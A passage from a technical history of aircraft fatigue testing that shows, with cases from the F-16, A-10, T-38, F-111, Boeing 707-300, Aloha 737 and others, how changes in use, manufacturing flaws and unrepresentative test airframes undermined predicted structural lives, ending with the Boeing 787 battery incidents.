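Miner's rule gives the same total whatever order the loads come in, but in real metal the order matters. A high load can slow the growth of cracks under the smaller loads that follow, as it did in the Comet's front section.

The National Research Council's *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997) describes two fatigue tests of the KC-135 tanker. In 1962, the Air Force tested a complete aircraft. Every 200 simulated flights, engineers raised the load to 90% of the design limit to mark the crack surfaces so that they could later trace the cracks' growth. The wing failed at 55,000 simulated hours. A second test in 1972 omitted the marking loads. By Miner's rule the wing should have lasted slightly longer without them, but it cracked more and failed at 43,200 hours.

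The Dutch air force found the same effect when it looked for ways to reduce fatigue in its F-16s. One option was to forbid the hardest turns. To test the effect of lower peak loads, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR applied recorded flight loads to metal specimens, first in full and then with the peaks cut from 9 g to about 8 g. The trimmed sequence was about 25% more damaging, NLR's Spiekhout reports in AGARD's *An Assessment of Fatigue Damage and Crack Growth Prediction Techniques* (1994). In his calculations, the damage kept rising as the cap was lowered to about 5.5 g and returned to its original level only at about 4 g, a limit too low to be practical for a fighter.

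Researchers have also disagreed about whether the rule errs on the safe side. Schijve thought it generally did when the average stress was tensile, but this didn't reassure him much, given how far off the rule could be. In the same 1994 AGARD volume as Spiekhout, Schütz and Heuler reported tests of five kinds of car component, with up to 80 copies of each, under realistic load sequences. The components usually broke when D was far below 1, much earlier than the rule predicts. Usage severity is therefore only a rough guide to how much a change of use will shorten fatigue life.

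### The F-16: new missions and more weight

General Dynamics designed the F-16 mainly for air-to-air combat, with a limit of 9 g and a life of 8,000 hours. Its fatigue test covered two lifetimes of the design spectrum and ended in March 1978, a few months before the first production aircraft flew. Some panels in the central fuselage and a few other spots cracked, and the company strengthened them.

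The aircraft's use and weight began to change almost as soon as it entered service. The National Research Council gives these figures:

| | Design | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missions | 55.5% | 28% (mid-1980s) |
| Air-to-ground missions | 20% | 57% (mid-1980s) |
| General flying | 24.5% | 15% (mid-1980s) |
| Design gross weight | 22,500 lb | 28,750 lb (later F-16C/D) |

A heavier aircraft needs more lift to make the same turn, so its wings bend more at every load factor. The F-16C and D had a maximum wing bending load 25% higher than the original A and B. If every load had risen by that much, the fourth-power assumption would give a usage severity of about 2.4.

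On all three kinds of mission, pilots also made more hard turns than the designers had assumed. Engineers attributed this to the F-16's limiter, an automatic control that keeps the aircraft from exceeding its permitted load factor. With the limiter, pilots could pull hard without worrying about overloading the airframe, so they did it more often, which probably added to fatigue.

In 1984 the F-16 programme office requested an independent review, which led to new tests. In the static test of October 1987, the left wing broke at about 85% of its intended strength. The new fatigue test ran from September 1987 to October 1989 and exposed about a dozen critical areas in 7,330 simulated hours, less than half the length of the original test. The bulkheads that hold the wings cracked at about 4,000 hours, and the engineers eventually stopped the test to replace them.

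By early 1991 the Air Force knew of 18 critical areas. The new fatigue test and later tests of components had revealed 15 of them, six of which had also cracked in service. Analysis had identified one more. The last two had cracked only on service aircraft, one of them where the vertical tail joins the fuselage. Flight recordings later showed that pilots were using the rudder while rolling, which loaded the tail more severely than even the new test had.

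For most of the structure, though, the second test was a good guide, since later cracks in the fleet generally appeared at hours fairly close to those in the test. A test of the same length under these loads in 1978 would therefore have found many of the weak areas, but nobody could have specified the loads then because the heavier aircraft and its new missions did not yet exist. Lockheed, which took over the F-16 business, included this among its lessons at the 1993 meeting recorded in the AGARD volume: "Still Difficult to Out Guess Weight and Usage Changes as Systems Mature".

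### The A-10: borrowed data and full tanks

The errors in the A-10's load spectrum were easier to foresee. Fairchild-Republic built the A-10 to attack ground targets from low altitude. Its designers took their load data largely from earlier attack aircraft, the A-7 and F-4, and aimed for a life of 6,000 hours. But an A-10 flying low had to dodge far more often than either.

The second error was to assume that each A-10 would carry only the fuel its mission required. The future operators and the contractor persuaded the Air Force's engineers to make this assumption, but Tactical Air Command then flew the aircraft with full tanks. According to the National Research Council, the two errors together made actual use about three times as severe as the design spectrum. The original 12,000-hour test therefore represented about 4,000 hours of real flying, and the Air Force had meanwhile decided it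 wanted 8,000 hours from each aircraft.

The test airframe had completed its 12,000 hours with some problems. Engineers repaired the wing and continued for another 3,480 hours under a harsher set of loads called spectrum 3, and they tested additional wing, tail and forward fuselage sections under the same loads. During the whole programme, the outer wing broke completely at two places, and a fuselage frame failed at about 82% of the design life. The company thickened the wing skins, and mechanics cold worked up to 1,500 bolt holes per wing to slow cracking. Cold working stretches the metal around a hole to leave it in compression, much as the overloads did to the Comet's window corners.

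Inspectors later found cracks elsewhere in service aircraft, including in the gun bay, the engine mountings and the main landing gear. An assessment in 1978 and 1979 had listed 68 critical areas, and by 1991 the list had grown to 103.

Spectrum 3, which was based on little flight data, also turned out to be wrong, this time because it was too severe. By 1991 the Air Force had tracked individual A-10s for 477,440 hours and had 5,895 hours of detailed recordings. These data showed that the fleet's use was harsher than the original design spectrum but milder than spectrum 3. The first correction of a spectrum may be based on only a few early recordings, and those flights can be as unrepresentative as the assumptions they replace.

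### The T-38: a trainer in fighter squadrons

The T-38, which carried student pilots in Air Training Command, had nearly the same structure as its sister aircraft, the F-5. In 1970 the lower wing skin of an F-5 failed from a fatigue crack about a fifth of an inch long. Northrop's later F-5 wings had thicker skins, which reduced the stress by about 20%, but the T-38 kept the thin skin because its use was fairly mild by comparison.

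That reasoning held only while the aircraft stayed with the training command. During the 1970s the Air Force moved some T-38s to Tactical Air Command, which used them to prepare pilots for fighters and to play the enemy in practice combat. The Thunderbirds display team also took T-38s, because fuel was short and its F-4s burned too much. Two T-38s then crashed after their wings failed. In the first, the crack started in the same area as the F-5's. The second was assigned to practice combat.

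Engineers took apart 14 wings to see how the change of use had affected them. Eleven had flown about 4,000 to 6,000 hours in ordinary training and then 500 to 700 hours in one of the harsher roles. Each of these had 12 to 90 small cracks in the highly stressed bolt holes. The other three had flown only in ordinary training and were essentially free of cracks.

The comparison group is only three wings, but the contrast is large. The harsher flying made up only about a tenth of the hours on the cracked wings. Someone who judged the T-38 by its training fleet's record would have seen no reason for alarm, even with many hours of evidence.

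It is less clear that the Air Force's problem was the lack of a representative test. Two T-38 fatigue tests had already failed in the same area of the wing, and a cracked wing had turned up at an air base in 1975. But the Air Force had not worked out how soon this known weakness would become dangerous in the new roles. The critical cracks could be less than a tenth of an inch long, too small for inspectors to find reliably, so the Air Force fitted thicker skins of a tougher alloy. It also ran further full-scale tests, and still had more planned in 1996, because the T-38's newer fighter-preparation role was apparently severe as well.

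### Loads that the counts leave out

An accurate count of load factors can still miss part of the damage. At high angles of attack, when the nose points well above the direction of flight, the F-15 and F/A-18 shed swirling air that helps their twin tails steer them. At intermediate angles the same air shakes the tails, which engineers call buffet. A tail that shakes twenty times a second receives 1,200 loads in a minute, while an accelerometer in the fuselage might count a single turn in that time.

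The first cracks on the F-15 appeared near the tops of the tails, where small pods were attached. According to the National Research Council, local repairs only moved the failures elsewhere. McDonnell Douglas solved the problem by analysing how the whole tail vibrated and stiffening it with layers of graphite composite.

Canada and Australia faced both buffet and a change of role with the F/A-18. Dabayeh, Yeung and Londei (2003), in *CF-18 Wing Full-scale Fatigue Testing And Structural Certification*, report that Canada bought 138 aircraft, delivered from 1982. The manufacturer's tests supported a life of 6,000 hours under severe US Navy use, which included carrier landings. Neither country had carriers, and Simpson, Landry and colleagues (2002), in *The Canadian and Australian F/A-18 International Follow-On Structural Test Project*, explain that flying from land made their use quite different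 from what the Navy had specified. A harsh test does not necessarily cover a different kind of use, because carrier landings and combat manoeuvres put heavy loads on different parts of the airframe.

The two countries began discussing joint tests in 1988, according to Aerospace Testing International. Canada took on a wing test that included buffet, and the test was still running when *Spectrum Editing* described its load sequence. The first Canadian aircraft were then about twenty years old. The delay was partly due to the complexity of the loads. Engineers had to measure them, reduce them to a manageable sequence and check that the cuts had not changed the damage.

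### When a design has margin to spare

Flying an aircraft much harder than its fatigue test assumed does not always shorten its planned life. As the F-15 gained weight and pilots flew it harder, the calculated time for a small flaw to grow to a dangerous size fell to about a quarter of its original value. The Air Force ran a new full-scale test under the harsher loads, and the results indicated that the aircraft could still reach its original goal of 8,000 hours.

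The F-15 owed this to a cautious design choice. McDonnell Douglas had used tight-fitting bolts that make holes more resistant to fatigue, but had ignored their benefit when it set the permitted stresses. Nobody had intended the margin to cover a change in use. The choice also meant that inspectors had to look more often for cracks that they could not easily find without removing the bolts.

For its P-3C patrol aircraft, the US Navy had relied on calculation instead of testing. FlightGlobal reports that the design life was 7,500 hours and that the fleet had come to average about 16,000. Estimates that the aircraft could reach 20,000 to 24,000 hours rested on analysis alone, according to the U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2004). The Navy began a full assessment in 2000, and a full-scale test followed about two years later. Defense Industry Daily's *P-3 Orion's SMIP Program Keeps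 on Rolling* says that problems appeared earlier than a 1980s algorithm had predicted, and that the Navy responded with special inspections, particularly of the undersides of the wings. An earlier test would have let the Navy check the algorithm before much of the fleet passed twice its design life.

### Counting damage instead of hours

The remedy that the Air Force had begun after the B-47 losses was to measure each aircraft's use and count its life in damage. Engineers multiply the hours flown in each kind of use by the usage severity of that use, and add up the results:

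equivalent hours = h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + h₃s₃ + …

Suppose a trainer flies 2,000 hours in a mild role with a severity of 0.8, then 1,500 hours in a harsh one with a severity of 2.5. It has flown 3,500 hours but used 5,350 hours of its tested life (1,600 + 3,750). Another trainer that has flown 3,500 hours, all in the mild role, has used only 2,800. If inspections were scheduled by flying hours, both aircraft would be due at the same point.

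Burd reports that the life of one part of the wing of the OV-10, a light observation and attack aircraft, was at most a third as long at George Air Force Base in California as at Patrick in Florida. The two bases flew the aircraft differently.

The Dutch air force started by monitoring a sample of its F-16s. According to Spiekhout, it wired five aircraft in each squadron, and later seven, to take a recorder attached to a strain gauge on a bulkhead that carries the wing loads. Pilots in a squadron shared its aircraft more or less at random, so NLR could measure the average damage for each type of mission and apply it to every aircraft's own list of missions. This method fails when an aircraft goes somewhere unusual, so NLR treated detachments, such as low-level flying in Canada, as separate types of mission.

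The measurements showed that flying in several squadrons was causing much more damage than the maintenance plan assumed. The air force did not want to make training easier, so NLR looked at what the aircraft carried under their wings. Weight near the wingtip partly offsets the upward bending from lift. When the laboratory recalculated the damage from recorded combat-training flights with different missiles and pylons, the results ranged from less than 60% to more than 120% of the original figure. The air force decided to fly as often as possible with four missiles, or dummies, at the outer wing stations.

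From 2003 the Dutch fitted recorders to every F-16. *Review of aeronautical fatigue investigations in the Netherlands* (Bos and Wanhill, 2011) describes a system with five strain gauges per aircraft, two of which measure loads on the tail. NLR converts the readings into an index in which 1.0 means the same damage as the reference use on which the inspection schedule is based. Unlike Miner's rule, the index accounts for how severe flights affect the damage done by milder flights that follow. Australia has also tracked fatigue damage on its F/A-18s for most of their thirty years in service (White, Molent and colleagues, *A History of Tracking Fatigue of the RAAF F/A-18 Hornet*).

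Burd points out that civil fatigue rules, unlike military ones, do not require anyone to keep evaluating how an aircraft is used after certification. This omission is less dangerous for airliners because they fly more predictable routes than fighters. It matters more for a civil aircraft that moves to firefighting or coastal patrol, where it flies low, in rougher air and with sharper manoeuvres.

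### What tracking cannot correct

Equivalent hours correct only for damage that engineers know how to calculate, at the places where they have thought to calculate it. A strain gauge near the wing root would not have revealed the F-16's tail problem. Equivalent hours also do not account for manufacturing flaws or for corrosion, which can progress while an aircraft is parked.

The F-15E illustrates the limit. Its crews were flying it close to its design spectrum, so a damage count would have put its usage severity near 1. But the F-15E also flew fast and low with many weapons under its wings, and shock waves around the weapons made fuselage panels vibrate until some cracked. The National Research Council reports that the cracks appeared only after the Air Force had cleared the aircraft to carry those weapons.

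Tracking also depends on an accurate estimate of how long the structure will last. The Air Force tracked each of its C-141 transports and converted its use into equivalent hours under a standard load spectrum. In assessments in the late 1970s and 1990, engineers predicted that widespread cracking in the joints between wing panels would begin at about 45,000 such hours. By late 1992 the fleet averaged about 35,000. Inspectors then found more cracks than expected, and the manufacturer reduced its estimate to 37,000. Aircraft past that point could stay in service only if the Air Force inspected more than 6,000 bolt holes on each one every 120 days.

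## 1969 to 2018: test airframes that were not built or aged like the fleet

Even with correct loads, a fatigue test is unrepresentative if the test airframe differs from the fleet. That airframe may lack a flaw that some production copies have, or come from an earlier version of the design. It is also usually new and dry, while much of the fleet is old and has spent years in damp air.

### The F-111's forging crack

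The F-111 was an American fighter-bomber whose wings swung back for high-speed flight. Each wing turned on a steel pivot fitting, and a steel box across the fuselage held the two fittings. To save weight, General Dynamics made these parts from D6ac, a very strong steel that stretched little before breaking.

Under the rules that followed the B-47 losses, the F-111 needed a full-scale fatigue test. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) describes the testing, which began in August 1968. The wing box broke after a few hundred hours, when a bolt fractured. It broke again in February 1969 at a bracket hole, and inspectors who checked 23 similar holes found more cracks. A new test article with improved holes and fasteners failed in June at 8,000 hours. After one more modification, another wing box reached 16,000 hours. The Air Force considered the test loads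 harsher than real flying and concluded that the result supported a life of 6,000 hours with a scatter factor of four.

On 22 December 1969 an F-111A lost its left wing in Nevada as it pulled up after firing rockets. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, report that the aircraft had flown 107 hours and was pulling about 3.5 g, less than half its design limit. The lower plate of the wing's pivot fitting contained a crack measuring 23.4 by 5.9 millimetres. Metallurgists believed the crack had formed as the steel cooled after its final forging. Fatigue had enlarged it only slightly before the plate broke.

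The manufacturer had inspected the fitting by three methods, and all of them missed the crack. One used a magnetic field to draw iron particles to any crack, but the field was too weak in a part of that size and shape. The ultrasonic method could not detect a crack at that angle to the surface. X-rays probably failed because the crack was tightly closed.

A larger scatter factor would not have prevented the accident. Lincoln explains that high-strength steel varies more in fatigue life than aluminium does, and may need a factor as high as 13. Applying that factor to the F-111's test would have given a safe life of about 1,850 hours, seventeen times what the lost aircraft had flown. Scatter factors allow for ordinary variation among sound parts, but this fitting had been cracked since manufacture.

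Although the Air Force never saw the same failure on another F-111 and could not reproduce it in the laboratory, it began to test every aircraft. Engineers cooled each one to −40 °C and loaded it to its design limits, 7.33 g upwards and 2.4 g downwards. Cold makes the steel more brittle, so a smaller crack is enough to break it. An aircraft that survived had no crack that large, and engineers could calculate how long a slightly smaller one would take to become dangerous in normal flight. They had tested 340 aircraft by February 1972, and they repeated the test after about 1,500 flying hours.

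By 2000 this programme had produced eleven major failures on the ground. Lincoln writes that each of those aircraft would otherwise have failed in service earlier than the fatigue test had predicted.

General Dynamics built 563 F-111s, and twelve of them (the eleven and the one that crashed) had a known flaw of this severity, so a test airframe picked at random from the production line would have had about a 2% chance of having one. To have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed airframe, the Air Force would have needed to test about 140. Some of the eleven flaws may have developed in service, in which case flaws present from manufacture were even rarer. The Air Force could not have afforded enough test airframes to be likely to include this kind of defect.

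### The Boeing 707-300's redesigned tailplane

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707-300 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather when the right half of its tailplane broke off. All six people on board died. The aircraft had flown 47,621 hours and made 16,723 landings.

*Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), the official British investigation, found that Boeing had fatigue-tested only the tailplane of an earlier model, the 707-100. In that test the top chord, the upper edge of the tailplane's rear beam, cracked after 240,000 simulated flights. Boeing also tested whether the old tailplane was fail-safe, meaning the rest of the structure could carry the flight loads after one main part broke. Engineers fitted a special pin where the top chord joined the fuselage, made the pin snap under load, and confirmed that the front beam then carried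 the load.

The 707-300 needed a larger tailplane, so Boeing redesigned the rear beam and added a third chord halfway up as a reserve. When test flights showed that the tailplane twisted too easily, Boeing stiffened it by replacing part of the aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin took a larger share of the load and passed it into the top chord through the fasteners near the fuselage. This made the tailplane stronger under a single heavy load but considerably weaker in fatigue. Boeing did not discover the weakness because it did not fatigue-test the new design. Neither American nor British rules specifically required it to.

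Boeing had certified the 707-300's tailplane as fail-safe and supported this with calculations, so the aircraft's approval did not formally depend on the 240,000 simulated flights. But the old tests still influenced the people who approved the new part. Boeing appears to have expected the new chords to last longer than the old ones because they had no abrupt changes of shape, and Wilkinson thought this reasonable. The American authorities considered the 707-100 tests alongside the calculations, and the British authorities relied on the American approval. The FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, a later review of the accident, concludes that the design differences made the earlier tests invalid for the later model.

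The pin test may have done more harm than the fatigue test. On the old tailplane, a broken pin was a fair substitute for a break anywhere along the top chord. Boeing assumed the same was true of the new one and did not analyse a break further out. The crack began 36 centimetres out from the pin, at the eleventh fastener hole, and grew for about 7,200 flights before the chord broke. The reserve chord then held for perhaps 100 flights.

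After the accident, Boeing cut the top chord of a test tailplane at the same place and loaded it. The designers had expected the load to pass through the middle chord to the fuselage. Instead, much of it went back up into the remaining stub of the top chord, pulling a flange off the middle chord. The beam broke at only about 35% more than the load of a normal landing approach.

A fatigue test of one correctly built tailplane would probably have revealed the weak chord because, unlike the F-111's forging crack, the weakness was present in every tailplane of this design. Inspectors found cracks in the rear beams of 38 of the 521 aircraft then flying with this tailplane. Wanhill, Molent and Barter report that a full-scale test after the accident reproduced the failure.

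There is some doubt about how early such a test would have found it, because Boeing's original fatigue analysis left out some of the loads on the tailplane. Flight measurements in the investigation showed that opening the speed brakes after touchdown shook the tailplane about five times a second, with loads of up to 80% of the largest in a typical flight. A test based on Boeing's analysis would have left out this shaking, so the chord would have lasted longer in the test than in service.

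Inspection could not make up for the missing test. Boeing allowed 24 minutes per side for a set of checks that included looking at the outside of the rear beam. Wilkinson judged that airlines' inspections could probably find a completely broken chord but not a partly cracked one. The reserve structure failed before anyone noticed the break. He pointed out that a structure with one reserve is no longer fail-safe once the main part has broken, so someone must find the break soon.

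The accident led American regulators to require, from December 1978, that makers of new airliner designs plan inspections on the assumption that cracks would occur. It also led regulators to end grandfathering, the practice of exempting a new version of an aircraft from full-scale tests because the maker had tested an older version.

### The Aloha 737's unglued joints

On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, and the crew landed it with the other 94 people aboard. The aircraft was nearly 19 years old and had made 89,680 landings in 35,496 flying hours.

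Boeing had joined the overlapping panels of the cabin skin with rivets and with cloth soaked in epoxy glue. Because it expected the glue to spread the load over the whole joint, it used thin skin and accepted rivet holes that tapered to a sharp edge, where cracks start easily. Wanhill, Molent and Barter report that the glue had bonded poorly in some places and not at all in others. Moisture entered the joint and corrosion forced the layers apart, which left the rivets to carry the load. Cracks then grew from many neighbouring rivet holes at the same time. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that these cracks had linked up quickly. The straps that Boeing had glued inside the skin to stop a tear from spreading had also come loose.

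A new, well-glued test article would not fail in this way, because its rivets never carry the full load. At the pace of de Havilland's Comet test, engineers could apply the Aloha aircraft's 89,680 cycles in less than a year, whereas its joints had spent 19 years in warm, salty air. Adding cycles would not make the test more representative, because the glue would still be sound.

A test could have revealed the defect only if it had used a joint that was badly glued and had then spent years in the damp. Even without such a test, Boeing had learned about the poor bonding from aircraft in service. It abandoned the process in 1972 and advised airlines on inspections in 1972, 1974 and 1987. The FAA ordered inspections in 1987. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* therefore gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the loose joints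 and fatigue damage.

Part of the maintenance problem was that Aloha scheduled its main structural inspection by flying hours, although a cabin skin fatigues with each flight. Aloha inspected every 15,000 hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its flights were very short. This aircraft averaged 24 minutes per landing, so 15,000 hours amounted to about 38,000 flights. Some were too short for the cabin to reach full pressure, so that count slightly overstates the fatigue. The NTSB also criticised the long calendar time between inspections, which had allowed loosening, corrosion and fatigue to build up together.

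Regulators and airlines responded with corrosion programmes that schedule inspections by calendar time. In 2011 the FAA also introduced a limit of validity, which in effect limits how long an airliner above 75,000 pounds may fly. To set it, the maker must use full-scale fatigue tests to find when cracking becomes widespread.

### Joints from service and joints from tests

Wanhill, Hattenberg and colleagues (2001), in *Practical investigation of aircraft pressure cabin MSD and corrosion*, examined how years of service affect cabin joints. At the Dutch laboratory NLR, they studied joints from five retired or working airliners and from a Fokker 100 airframe that had been through a full-scale test. They also used NASA's results from a Boeing 747-400 test and the findings on the Aloha aircraft.

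Fatigue cracks grew at very similar rates in all these joints, whether the loads came from airline flights or from a test rig. The team found no case where a corrosion pit had started the rows of cracks at neighbouring rivet holes. Fast full-scale tests therefore seem to reproduce this kind of cracking well. Small laboratory specimens reproduce it poorly, because cracks grew much more slowly in them.

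The team also estimated how many flights each joint had made before steady crack growth began.

| Joint | Source of the loads | Flights before cracks began | Total flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAC 1-11 | Airline service | 47,000 to 56,000 | 75,158 |
| Fokker 100 | Test at 110% of design load | 60,000 to 70,000 | 126,250 |
| Boeing 747-400 | Test at design load | 5,000 to 15,000 | 60,000 |

The three joints had different designs, so the table does not show whether service or testing starts cracks sooner.

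Two other joints had corrosion damage that no fast test produces. One, from a Boeing 727, was severely corroded on the inside. Most of its small fatigue cracks had started from cracks that corrosion had already made. A few had started at the rivet holes, probably because corrosion products, which take up more room than the metal they replace, had pushed the sheets apart. The other joint, from a Fokker F28, had lost much of its thickness to corrosion on the outside but had no fatigue cracks, although it came from a place where they were common.

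The Dutch team concluded that joints of this type have either a fatigue problem or a corrosion problem. If so, a test rig that only applies pressure cycles can reveal only the fatigue problem. The team did not settle whether damp air makes fatigue cracks grow faster, so it started very slow tests in wet and dry air.

The evidence comes from a few aircraft with skins of one aluminium alloy, and the separation between fatigue cracking and corrosion does not hold everywhere. By 1997, Australian engineers had found fatigue cracks together with corrosion pits in the centre sections of MB-326H trainers.

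### The MB-326H's badly drilled holes

The Royal Australian Air Force bought 97 of these Italian-designed jets between 1967 and 1972. A full-scale fatigue test in 1974 and 1975 set the wing's safe life, the time it could fly before the air force had to replace it. In the mid-1980s the Commonwealth Aircraft Corporation fitted new spars, the main beams of the wings.

On 22 November 1990 one of the refitted aircraft lost its left wing in a 6.5 g manoeuvre. It had flown 2,188 hours since the refit, about 70% of the safe life. The fatigue crack had started at a bolt hole that should have had a flat bottom. During the refit, someone had drilled through to the inner surface of the metal, which greatly raised the stress there.

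Inspectors then found cracks from badly made holes in four other wings. One was the right wing of the crashed aircraft, and when engineers took it apart they also found many cracks at holes of normal quality. This put the safe life of the whole fleet in doubt. Engineers dismantled nine more wings that had flown many hours and used marks on the fracture surfaces to work out how fast the cracks had grown. They calculated a new safe life of 47% of the original, which would have reduced the usable fleet from 69 aircraft to 11. A larger study, covering more than 1,000 bolt holes and 103 cracks, gave 52%, and the air force settled on 50%.

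It considered and rejected another full-scale fatigue test because the test would have taken too long and the two estimates already agreed. It bought thirty new sets of wings instead. After two trainers with new wings collided in 1994, engineers checked the quality of the holes in the damaged wings. The quality was similar to that in the old wings, so the new wings received a similar limit.

Testing one refitted wing in the 1980s would probably have shown that the safe life was too long, since even normal holes were cracking, but it would have found a hole as bad as the one that failed only by luck. The 1970s test article caused only part of the error. A later review found that engineers had also been too optimistic when they calculated the safe life from its results. After the accident, the air force set up a structural integrity programme for each of its fleets, as the US Air Force had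 done after 1958.

### The F-15C's thin longeron and the F-35B's repaired bulkheads

In November 2007 the forward fuselage of an F-15C broke off in flight because an upper longeron (a long fuselage beam) had cracked. The longeron was thinner than the drawings specified. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) classifies the accident under unexpectedly high local stress, possibly combined with manufacturing defects.

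A modest error in thickness can use up a large safety margin. If a beam has 80% of its intended thickness, the same force produces 25% more stress in it. If damage rises as the fourth power of stress, the beam's life falls to about 41% of what a test of a correct beam would show. The F-15's full-scale test supported an 8,000-hour life only for aircraft whose parts matched those of the test article.

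The test article for the F-35B, the version of the fighter that can land vertically, gradually stopped matching the fleet, according to the Pentagon's operational test office in its annual report for the 2018 fiscal year. The article completed a second simulated lifetime of 8,000 hours in February 2017. By then engineers had repaired and modified so many of its bulkheads and other parts that it no longer represented the wing-carrying structure of production aircraft, which the maker had redesigned. The programme cancelled the planned third lifetime. It had obtained money for a new test article built like the later aircraft, but had not yet ordered one.

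Until then the test had been useful, because the early production aircraft shared the weaknesses it exposed. The test office warned that some of those aircraft might last only 2,100 hours instead of the required 8,000. But the repairs that kept the test article running also made it less representative of the later aircraft, much as Boeing's patches had done to its B-47 wing in 1958.

### Assuming that every aircraft has a flaw

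No single fatigue test article could contain every flaw in a fleet. That explains why testing missed the F-111's forging crack, and largely explains why it missed the worst-drilled hole in the MB-326H. It does not excuse the lack of a test on the 707-300's tailplane, because every aircraft had the same weak design.

Engineers use damage tolerance to guard against flaws that a test article lacks. They assume that every aircraft leaves the factory with a crack in the worst place, calculate how fast it would grow, and schedule inspections to find it before the part breaks. The US Air Force made this compulsory in standards from 1974 and 1975, after the F-111 accident and early cracking in the wings of its C-5A transport.

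For a part that inspectors can reach, the standard required that the assumed crack not cause failure within two inspection periods. Suppose a crack at a bolt hole starts at 1.27 millimetres, one of the sizes in the standard, and doubles in length every 1,000 flying hours. The part breaks when the crack reaches 20 millimetres.

1. The crack needs about four doublings, or 4,000 hours, to become critical. The first inspection must take place within 2,000 hours.
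2. If inspectors find nothing, engineers do not conclude that the part is sound. They assume that it has the largest crack the inspectors could have missed, say 5 millimetres.
3. That crack needs only two more doublings, or 2,000 hours. The next inspection must follow within 1,000 hours.

If inspectors cannot reach a part, a crack assumed to be in it must not grow large enough to break it within two design lifetimes. Civil regulators do not accept this approach as damage tolerance.

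The method does not require a test article with the right flaw, but its results depend on the flaw that engineers assume. For a surface crack in a part with no reserve, the standard assumed a depth of 3.18 millimetres. The F-111 crack that helped to create the rule measured 5.9 millimetres in its smaller dimension. The assumption is safe only if factory inspections reliably find anything larger, and three inspection methods had missed the F-111's crack.

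Engineers must also choose the right places to assume a crack. Boeing's designers had carefully considered a break in the 707-300's top chord, but at the wrong point. The calculation also needs realistic loads, because a crack grows sooner in an aircraft that is used more severely than planned.

Inspectors sometimes miss cracks, too. Lincoln explains that the Air Force bases its inspection intervals on a crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time. Two independent inspections would both miss such a crack one time in a hundred, which is a small risk for one crack, but an old fleet may have hundreds. He thought inspectors were much more likely to miss a significant crack than a factory was to deliver an aircraft with a flaw larger than the assumed one. He therefore advised recalculating the risk for ageing aircraft and shortening the intervals if necessary.

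Damage tolerance works less well when many small cracks grow together, as they did in the Aloha joint. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, presents the Aloha aircraft's safe landing as very strong justification for damage-tolerant design. Wanhill, Molent and Barter instead attribute the aircraft's survival to great good fortune, because the straps that should have limited the tear had come unglued. Their explanation fits the condition of the joint better.

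The KC-135 tanker's wing lasted about 55,000 hours in the 1962 fatigue test, but in fourteen cases a crack suddenly ran through part of the lower wing skin on service aircraft with only 1,800 to 5,000 hours. The wing could survive this if the neighbouring skin was sound. But analysis showed that a crack of just one millimetre in one of about twenty nearby fastener holes would leave the wing too weak to carry the highest loads expected in service.

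Engineers took apart six wings from service aircraft to see how often such cracks occurred together. They found 245 cracks at least 1.27 millimetres long, and 29 dangerous pairs. An Air Force engineer estimated from these findings that the fleet would lose between one and fourteen aircraft by 13,000 hours, the life the Air Force had planned after its fatigue tests. Other wings, with only 8,000 to 10,000 hours, were in even worse condition. The engineers then recommended new lower wing skins at 8,000 to 9,000 hours, and the Air Force completed the replacement without losing an aircraft.

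## 2005 to 2014: the Boeing 787 battery

Boeing partly applied damage tolerance to the lithium-ion batteries of its 787 airliner. It accepted that a cell might short-circuit internally, but concluded that the damage would stop at that cell. Its main evidence was a test of a single battery in November 2006. In January 2013, damage spread from cell to cell in the batteries of two aircraft, in incidents within nine days of each other.

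### Eight cells in a metal case

Each 787 carries two large batteries of the same model. The main battery, in the forward equipment bay, powers some of the aircraft's electrical equipment. The other, in the rear equipment bay, starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity when the engines are off. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the system that contained the batteries. Thales chose GS Yuasa of Kyoto to develop and make them, and work on the basic design began in 2005.

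The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes the resulting battery as eight cells in an aluminium case, arranged in two rows of four and wired in series to give about 30 volts. Each cell has a steel case containing three flattened rolls of copper and aluminium foil, each about nine metres long. A thin plastic separator keeps the two foils apart, and a flammable liquid called the electrolyte carries charge between them.

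If the foils touch through the separator, the cell has an internal short circuit. A large current flows through the contact and heats the cell. At about 130°C the separator melts, which lets the foils touch over a wider area, and chemical reactions in the hot cell release more heat. This self-sustaining rise in temperature is called thermal runaway, and it cannot be stopped. Pressure builds in the cell until it bursts a safety vent, releasing smoke and electrolyte.

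Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, shorted a single 787 battery cell for the investigators. The cell reached about 66°C after five seconds, 260°C after 27 seconds and 320°C after 90 seconds. The plastic plates between the cells melt at about 250°C.

### Boston, Takamatsu and Narita

On 7 January 2013 a Japan Airlines 787 was parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo Narita. After the passengers had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the rear cabin. A mechanic opened the rear equipment bay and saw two small flames at the front of the APU battery. Firefighters removed the battery about 80 minutes after the first call, and one of them was slightly hurt. The aircraft had been in service with the airline for 18 days and had flown 169 hours. The NTSB concluded that a short circuit in cell 5 or cell 6 had started a thermal runaway that spread to the other cells.

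The next failure happened in flight on 16 January. An All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing past 32,000 feet over the island of Shikoku when its pilots received a battery warning and noticed a burning smell. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) reports that they landed at Takamatsu twenty minutes later and evacuated the aircraft. Four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries on the slides. Heat had destroyed the main battery but had not started a fire. The battery had been on the aircraft for three months and about 457 flight hours.

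Both Japanese airlines stopped flying the 787 that day. The FAA grounded the American aircraft, and authorities in other countries grounded theirs. American 787s could return to service in April, once they had a redesigned battery.

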